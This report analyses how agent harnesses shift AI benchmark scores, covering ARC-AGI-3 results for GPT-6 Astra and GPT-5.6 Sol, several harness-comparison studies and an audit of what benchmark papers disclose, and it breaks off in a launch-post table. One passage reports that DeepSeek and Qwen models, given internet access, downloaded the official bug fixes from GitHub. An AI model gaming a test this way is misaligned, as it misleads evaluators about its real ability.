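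The first conclusion is well supported, at least for TR87, because a model that could not read the grid would hardly have scored 97.1%. The second needs evidence from more than these two games. The researchers had not worked with either TR87 or BP35, so the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on the other. The Duke harness gave the model a better way to use its own history, which may be what the official set-up lacked.

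At launch, the best official score was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. ARC Prize then studied 160 recordings of two newer models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed their failures to their reasoning. Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%, tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, often came up with the right idea but then went back to guessing that the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 could not compress what it had observed into a theory.

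### OpenAI's experiment in July 2026

This analysis prompted OpenAI to look at its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. OpenAI found the score puzzling because Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness.

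OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. At each step, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids.

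OpenAI replaced both features with compaction and retained reasoning, two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning kept Sol's earlier thinking available. On the public set, Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

This casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may well keep reopening settled questions, as GPT-5.5 did. But OpenAI tested Sol rather than GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 formed and kept theories, though wrong ones, under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The harness probably made an existing weakness look worse.

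OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and that a test should match how people use the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But both settings are general-purpose, unlike the custom harnesses that ARC Prize had banned, and its co-founder François Chollet accepted them as legitimate.

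OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. It also ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sol scored 95.35% on the same games with a task-specific harness called Schema. In Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. But the score includes selective retries. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. As with pass@k, they used the benchmark's own grader to choose between the attempts.

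### The two GPT-6 Astra results

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it under both conditions on the semi-private set. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two scores, in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
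|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline figures are the best score in each harness, and they come from different levels of effort. At equal effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness, so it has no single "harness effect" on this test. Effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness, but in the adapter Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", 34 points above the best Standard result.

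That bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation. If "none" means that the model produced no private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, and the gap of 61.5 points must come from how the two harnesses handled the rest of the conversation. The lack of private reasoning might also explain why "none" scored twice as high as "low" in the Standard harness. A model that thinks in its visible reply can carry that thinking forward as notes, while one that thinks briefly in private loses it. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation, and chance could account for some of the difference. Its *Official Testing Policy* states that each score comes from a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may not mean much.

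More effort mostly made the runs cheaper. A likely reason is that an agent that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. These figures exclude every game that Astra could solve only with the adapter.

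ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. It provides all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize promised to report and clearly label both kinds of result from then on.

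The 62.7% score measures Astra's play when it has to manage its own written notes, and the 99.9% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory system. Neither is the model's "true" score. People playing these games remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably the closer match to the human test. With the adapter at max effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But people in the test centre could not run code, so ARC Prize treats a further experiment, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners, as a result for the model and its tools combined.

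The next generation of models shows the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a provider adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes ARC Prize's Standard score of 70.3% for the same model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and gives Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Fable 5.2 is therefore almost nine points ahead in the Standard harness but about two points behind on the results page. Its 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapter, in which case each model had its own company's memory features. Because both scores are so close to the maximum, the two-point gap is weak evidence of which model is better.

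### Which scores can be compared

| Score | Model | Harness | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness, July | Semi-private |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness, July | Public |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | Public |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness, July | Semi-private |
| 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private |
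| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private |
| 70.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private |
| 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private |
| 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private |

The comparison that spread most widely in September set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Astra had an adapter that Sol did not, so this comparison credits the new model with the adapter's whole benefit. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and did not name the harness in that sentence. The technology site TNW also printed the mismatched comparison, but acknowledged the mismatch in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and recommended comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% instead.

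ARC Prize's own results page makes the mistake easy to repeat. As of late November, it had a single column for ARC-AGI-3 with no harness labels, despite the promise to label every result. The column listed Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16% alongside the GPT-6 models' adapter scores, so readers would see a large jump over the summer, part of which came from the change of harness.

Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is much better, since both are semi-private scores at max effort in ARC Prize's own harness. But the comparison is fair only if that harness stayed the same from July to September. ARC Prize did change it earlier in the year. Its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from around the beginning of June, linked to a revised default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry context forward. Sol's test came after that revision, so the new prompt affects comparisons with the spring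 scores but not this one.

There is no record of a further change before September, but the records are too incomplete to rule one out. The toolkit's changelog has no entry after April 14, so it omits even the June revision. The descriptions of the harness also differ. In July, OpenAI described a history that lost its oldest messages, and in September, ARC Prize described notes that a model could keep throughout a game. Both descriptions could be true of the same software, or ARC Prize could have improved how the harness preserves notes. ARC Prize's documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, still labeled the software a beta version in November.

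The budget might also have changed. In June, after Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to test, ARC Prize announced a hard limit on spending per game. Its current policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems below that amount are shown. Every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000. If a limit cut Sol's games short in July but did not apply to Astra, some of the improvement is due to higher spending. Astra is very likely the much stronger player, but the 55-point gain is uncertain. ARC Prize could remove most of the doubt by publishing the harness version and spending limit beside each score.

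The Decoder's headline compares scores from different test sets. Sol's 38.3% is from the public set, while Opus 5's 30.2% is from the semi-private set. OpenAI tested Sol with its own settings, and ARC Prize ran Opus 5 in the official harness. Sol ran at max effort, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 ran only at high because the testing window was so short. In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If the same ratio applied with OpenAI's settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private set, below Opus 5. This is only an illustration, since the ratio may not hold in a different harness, but it shows that the published figures cannot support the claim that Sol beat Opus 5.

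ARC Prize has also contradicted itself about which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3*, the launch paper, calls the public set "materially easier" than the private games. But under ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in November, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so semi-private scores should be higher. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit the launch paper. ARC Prize revised 15 games on April 14, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because the launch paper is dated April 20 and Sol's scores came later still. Which set is easier could depend on the model, with weak models picking up points on the easy early levels of the public games and strong models finding the semi-private games easier. The policy gives no figures that would test this.

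The question matters beyond the dispute over Sol because ARC Prize uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect whether the semi-private games have leaked. It accepts outside submissions only if the two scores are within 15 points of each other. To interpret a gap of that size, it needs to know which score should be higher.

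## How far do scores move when only the harness changes?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 cover only one model and one test. Other researchers have held a model fixed and changed its harness on coding, web browsing, customer service and office work, and the scores moved by between zero and nearly 48 percentage points. Scores moved most when one harness suited the task and the other lacked something the task needed. When the harnesses were finished general-purpose products, scores usually differed by less than ten points, and many of those differences were no larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

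### Specialised against general-purpose harnesses

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On most benchmarks, they used a harness that earlier researchers had made for that kind of task. On two, they also compared the task-specific harness with a general-purpose one that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. These two were CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, and a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software-bug test SWE-bench.

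The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on the coding tasks. The coding result is stronger evidence, because if the two harnesses were equally good, the specialised one would win at least 11 of 12 by chance only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 7% for at least nine. The gaps on the coding tasks were also very large. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard scores in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% in the general-purpose harness, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. With 50 tasks and mostly single runs, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly nine points, far too small to explain a gap of 34.

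The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. But Kapoor and colleagues overstated the cost of SWE-Agent, the specialised coding harness, because they counted repeated text at full price when the model's provider bills it at a discount.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models scored higher in one specialised harness, Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models scored higher in another, SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The paper illustrates the effect on cost by comparing GPT-5 in SeeAct, at $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, at $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two points. Because the models also differ, the ninefold cost gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

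A harness can also raise a score by giving the agent answers. The official harness for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test, included examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs and analysing the logs with an AI tool. They discarded the results, which without the logs would have looked like the product of good harness design.

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximums, so the usual effect may be smaller. Epoch calls the harness the biggest influence on overall performance, but later in the same post it calls the company hosting the model the biggest source of variation, especially for open models. Kimi K2 Thinking is an open model, so a clean test of how the harness affects its score must also keep the host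 the same.

### Finished products against one another

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three existing open-source products, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each model attempted 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once in each product. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The largest gap, eight points, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points, so the study is too small to establish a difference or rule out a large one.

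The study is better known for reporting that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen), but this ratio is hard to believe. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks, so it used about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or about 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. A harness normally resends the instructions and the conversation at every turn, which would take far more than 750 tokens. Goose's total probably leaves out most of this repeated text, while OpenCode's includes it. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap but still describe the ratio as robust.

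*Harness-Bench*, a larger comparison, supports this doubt. Its revised version (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 20,454 runs on 300 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing expense claims against a policy. Goose cost slightly more than OpenCode, even though it used fewer tokens per task (249,000 versus 331,000).

The revised benchmark covers ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, and seven of the models on 26 tasks with images or other media. Each combination attempted each task once. On the general tasks, the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Part of the reason is that Qwen kept calling file-reading tools that Goose doesn't have, while other models in Goose read the same files through the command line.

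The size of the effect also depends on the measure. These scores give partial credit for each finished part of a task. If only fully completed tasks count, GLM-5.3 ranges from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode, although its partial-credit scores in those harnesses differ by less than two points. On Yao and colleagues' held-out tasks, choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the average score.

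*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how much scores change when the same model is rerun in the same harness, which none of these other studies did systematically. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

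Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A few pairings of model and harness showed larger gaps. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks in each of two runs.

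Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks will usually detect a five-point gap, but one with 45 tasks will detect a 13-point gap only about half the time. They also found a problem unrelated to harness design: in early runs with internet access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official bug fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

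### How many decisions the harness takes over

A harness can also move scores by making models look alike. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied this with ComtradeBench, a test they had published earlier. An agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from an unreliable server, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the clean data. They compared three levels of control:

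- At L0, the harness retries, turns the pages, cleans the data and submits it. The model only fills in a template.
- At L1, the model decides whether to retry or skip after a server error, and the harness does the rest.
- At L2, the model makes all these decisions and writes out the final records itself.

At L0, seven models submitted the same data on a task with duplicate records, so they tied with perfect scores. On the benchmark's original leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. At L2, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means that the agent submitted exactly the right records. L1 did not distinguish the models, because they never chose to skip in 120 attempts.

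The L2 scores measure more than decision-making. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted nothing at L2, so its zero reflects a failure to copy out the data. The test is also narrow, with five tasks of one kind. It does show that a harness can erase all the differences between models' scores, so models may tie on a benchmark only because the harness completed the tasks for them.

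Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran three models in the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench (also called TAU-bench). One model's score moved by as much as 26.7 points between harnesses. Each combination of model and harness had one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so this gap equals four tasks. The researchers found no statistically significant differences.

### The crossed experiment

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim for the harness, arguing that it often matters more than the choice of model when the models are similarly capable and the tasks are long. They tested this with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses of their own, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the nine model-harness combinations twice on every task.

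H₁ is a bare loop that keeps the full history, passes raw error messages to the model and never retries a failed tool call. H₂ summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary failures. H₃ adds self-checks, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each cell shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Model variance |
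|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| H₂ | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| H₃ | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The harness variance of a model M measures how far its three scores lie from their own average:

HV(M) = ⅓ Σ [B(M, H) − average of M's scores]², summed over the three harnesses

GLM-5.1 averages 58.17 across the harnesses, so its scores deviate by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33 points. The squares add up to 88.67, and dividing by three gives a variance of 29.56. The average variance over the three models is (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48. The same calculation for the three models' scores within each harness gives an average model variance of (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the published ratio of 7.8. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because variances are in squared points. The corresponding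 standard deviations are 4.3 and 1.5 points, a ratio of 2.8.

Both averages include the interaction, which is how much better a harness suits one model than another. Separating it out leaves 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. Most of the variation in this grid therefore comes from H₃ being better than H₁ with every model. The logs suggest this is because the model in H₁ often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The checks in H₃ caught failed edits and incomplete fixes before submission.

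### How the choice of models and harnesses shapes the ratio

Zhang and colleagues picked these three models because they scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard: 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it also makes the model variance small by design, whereas they built the harnesses to differ. Adding a fourth model that scored ten points below the others' average in every harness, with a typical harness variance, would lower the ratio of harness variance to model variance to 0.9. If it scored 20 points below, the ratio would be 0.24.

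Harness-Bench makes it possible to check this with real data. The table applies the same formulas to its general-task scores.

| Models | Harness variance | Model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' three | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| All ten in Harness-Bench | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.55 |
| Nine, without Qwen3.8-27B | 4.8 | 15.0 | 0.32 |
| Eight, also without Gemma-4-31B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.96 |

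Across all ten models, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of harness. Among the eight strongest, the two have about the same effect, and each corresponds to a spread of only about two points, some of which may be chance. The ratio of 7.8 doesn't hold even for another group of fairly similar models, at least when the harnesses are finished products.

### Which conclusions survive sampling error

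A score of 58% on 200 independent attempts has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 points. But each cell contains only 100 different tasks, each attempted twice. If the second attempts added no new information, the standard error would be 4.9 points. When the score is used to estimate performance on other tasks of the same kind, its standard error lies between these two figures. The difference between two cells has a standard error of about five to seven points. This estimate is cautious because all the cells share the same tasks, so some of the error cancels out when they are compared.

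H₃ beats H₁ by 10.0 points on average across the models. The standard error of that average is about three to four points, so the gain is very probably real. GLM-5.1's 13-point gain is probably real too. The 8.5-point gains of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 are less certain individually.

The differences between models could be due to chance. The largest gap within a harness is five points, between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in H₃, which is no more than one standard error. If the three models were equally good and the errors in their cells were independent, chance alone would produce a model variance of about 8, more than three times the 2.37 in the grid. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the model variance from zero, and dividing by it can give a ratio of almost any size. The second run's ratio of 6.76 is only weak support for the first run's 8.72, because both runs used the same tasks, models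 and harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, where two models swap places when the harness changes. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts. Those gaps were exact ties in the first run, so these reversals did not appear. The other three appear in both runs, and in each of them GLM-5.1 moves ahead in H₃. These three may well be repeatable on the same 100 tasks. But if those tasks are treated as a sample of tasks in general, even the clearest reversal, a 7.5-point swing between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, is only about one standard error.

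The two runs also agree surprisingly well, with the number of tasks solved differing by at most one in all nine cells. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, 6 to 8% of outcomes changed. At that rate, the number solved in two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three, and nine pairs as close as these would occur in roughly one experiment in a thousand. The three models may have been unusually consistent. There may also have been earlier runs, since the paper calls these "final runs" and refers to "selected final artifacts". In either case, the close agreement doesn't guarantee that someone else's repeat would give the same scores.

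The experiment therefore shows that these models solved about ten percentage points more of the tasks with a harness that had memory management, retries and checks than with a bare loop. This is a narrower conclusion than the one the experiment is known for. It doesn't establish that the harness matters 7.8 times as much as the model, or that the ranking of these models depends on the harness.

### Why the studies disagree

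| Study | Test | Models and harnesses | Tasks and runs | Effect of the harness on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, small version | 12 comparisons of two harnesses | 50 tasks, mostly once | Up to nearly 48 points |
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | Two models | Not given in its post | Up to 11 and 15 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 100 tasks, twice | 8.5 to 13 points |
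| Yao and colleagues | Harness-Bench, general tasks | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 tasks, once | 5.0 to 9.5 points; 39.2 for one model |
| Vats and Golev | Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 tasks, once | 2 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han | SWE-bench Verified | 4 models, 3 harnesses | 445 tasks, once or twice | About 2 to 9 points |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | τ-bench | 3 models, 4 harnesses | 15 tasks, once | Up to 26.7 points |

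Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses the researchers compared. Four of these studies use versions of SWE-bench Verified, yet the score differences they report range from about two points to 48. Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialised coding harness with a general one, and Zhang and colleagues compared a full harness with a deliberately bare loop. Liu and Han compared three products that coding agents already run on. Developers of mature products have presumably fixed most of the problems that make a harness fail outright, which leaves less room for scores to differ.

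A bare loop can also do well. In Liu and Han's tests, the minimal mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code. The effect depends on whether the harness lacks something that the particular model needs for the particular task. Sometimes only the connection to the benchmark is incomplete. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that reflects how carefully someone installed the harness.

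Task length is a less convincing explanation. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks, but people rated 91 of their 100 tasks as taking less than an hour, and each attempt had at most 50 steps. Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks were rated at an hour or more, and no harness had a clear lead on them on average. The number of steps may be a better guide than the time a person would need, because a long conversation can overflow the context window. With Qwen3.8-27B, overflow ended 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction. The other two harnesses also failed most of those tasks, so better memory would have helped with only a few.

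Cost varies more than the pass rate, even excluding the doubtful 40-fold figure. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, without solving detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the difference was only 8%. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, yet fully completed fewer tasks.

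### Whether the gap narrows as models improve

Stronger models seem to depend less on which general-purpose product they run in. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76 across ten models, or −0.67 without Qwen). Epoch AI also found larger harness effects in weaker models. On Liu and Han's larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5's scores stayed within about two points of each other across the three harnesses. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, solved almost the same number of the 45 hardest tasks when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line, or used a release from a year earlier.

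Part of this is a ceiling effect, because Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95% of the larger task set and no harness could have added much. But it solved only about four-fifths of the 45 hardest tasks, and even there the harnesses differed by at most two tasks. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average in Harness-Bench, varied by 6.6 points between harnesses. Its share of fully completed tasks, a stricter measure, varied by 9.1 points, from 23.0% to 32.1%.

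ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest counterexample, since a change in memory moved the score of GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than most in these studies, by 36 to 81 points at equal effort. The difference may depend on what the harness removes. A capable model can work around a missing tool, as other models did in Goose by reading files through the command line, but it can't use information that the harness has deleted. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness replaced the results of the model's tool calls with a notice before they reached the model. Even a better model would have had to request the same results again.

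These studies compare strong and weak models from about the same period. To measure a trend, a study would need to test successive generations of a model with the same harnesses on tasks that stay difficult, and none of these does. As models improve, evaluators move to longer tasks, where an agent relies more on what its harness preserves. The harness's effect on scores could therefore shrink on today's coding tests but remain large on the tests that replace them.

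## What do published agent results disclose about the harness?

The researchers in the previous section could measure harness effects because they chose the harnesses themselves. Someone who reads a score in a benchmark paper or launch post knows only what the publisher disclosed. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines these disclosures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. One report had used the official agent loop and the other a custom loop, and the label for the official loop had since moved to a different version.

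### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program without acting in an environment. They looked in each paper and its public code repository for five kinds of information:

- Benchmark identity: the version of the test, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader.
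- Harness specification: the harness and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the exact software environment.
- Inference settings: the model, the service or software that ran it, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the date.
- Cost: tokens, tool calls, time and money.
- Failure breakdown: a count of each type of failure, such as timeouts or endless loops.

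A paper gets 1 for each field it fully discloses, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply. The harness field does not apply to static benchmarks.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
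| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money it took to run the models on the test. AgentBench, a set of eight environments, came closest by giving an approximate number of model calls. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a score comes from one attempt per task or from a search through a thousand attempts.

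None of the eight fully specified the test environment either. Agent tests often run in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and the programs the agent needs. Several papers identified the container by a tag, a label such as "latest" that the publisher can later attach to different contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a code computed from the contents that changes whenever they do. A missing digest was enough to keep an otherwise detailed paper at 0.5 for its harness. The harness field also has no separate item for memory, although a change in memory moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. Readers can therefore learn little from a score of 0.5 about whether a paper disclosed the parts of the harness that matter most.

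In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness field raises the average score for agent benchmarks, although they suggest the opposite. Agent benchmarks average 0.44 on that field and 0.38 overall, and the overall average would fall to 0.36 without it. The gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from the other fields, especially cost and benchmark identity. Part of the cost gap reflects inconsistent scoring. MBPP, a static programming test, got 1 for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got 0 although its paper also reported training compute. Giving MBPP 0 too would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59, still far above the agent average of 0.38.

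### How SWE-bench scored 0.20

The SWE-bench paper tied for the lowest score in the audit. It gives the number of problems (2,294), their location and the rule for counting one as solved. It doesn't specify a version for the dataset or the grader, so it got 0.5 for identity.

The paper scored 0 for harness disclosure. Its researchers gave each model a prompt and asked for a finished patch, without an agent loop. The paper includes the prompt template but lists no tools, no stopping rule beyond producing a patch, and no environment image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered marking the field "not applicable", which would have raised the overall score to 0.25.

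The paper got another 0.5 for inference settings. It names the models and states that each made one attempt per problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. It omits the date and the software that ran the one open model. Cost scored 0 because the only figure reported is for training the open model, which took 20 hours on four graphics processors. The failure breakdown also scored 0 because SWE-bench describes typical weaknesses, such as primitive Python code, but doesn't count them. The average is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.20.

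Another auditor could easily have reached a different figure. AgentBench scored 1 for inference settings even though, like SWE-bench, it left out the date and the software for its open models. Scoring SWE-bench as leniently would have raised its figure to 0.30.

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass. For two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench, that person read only the abstract and the repository's introductory page, because a web version of each paper failed to load. A 0 for either may only mean that the detail was in the unread part. The result doesn't depend on these two papers, since the agent average without them is 0.40.

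The choice of documents is a more serious limitation. A paper that introduces a benchmark has to explain the test, and its scores are often just a first demonstration. The scores that shape public opinion of a new model usually come from the company selling it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect more recent agent papers to disclose more about the harness, but they didn't audit any. They also remark that companies tend to publish costs that academics omit.

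### What a launch post states beside a score

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes a results table with 17 footnotes. In a general note, OpenAI says that each score is the maximum at any effort level, and that it ran its own models in a research environment or through the API, where prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT. The table below shows what else the results table and footnotes disclose about four of Astra's scores. OSWorld 2.0 tests desktop computer use, FrontierCode tests programming, and this version of ExploitBench tests whether an agent can exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser.

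| Detail | ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% | OSWorld 2.0, 72.6% | FrontierCode 1.1 Main, 53.3% | ExploitBench (June–August 2026), 39.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Footnote: name only | Not stated | Footnote: added instructions | Not stated |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
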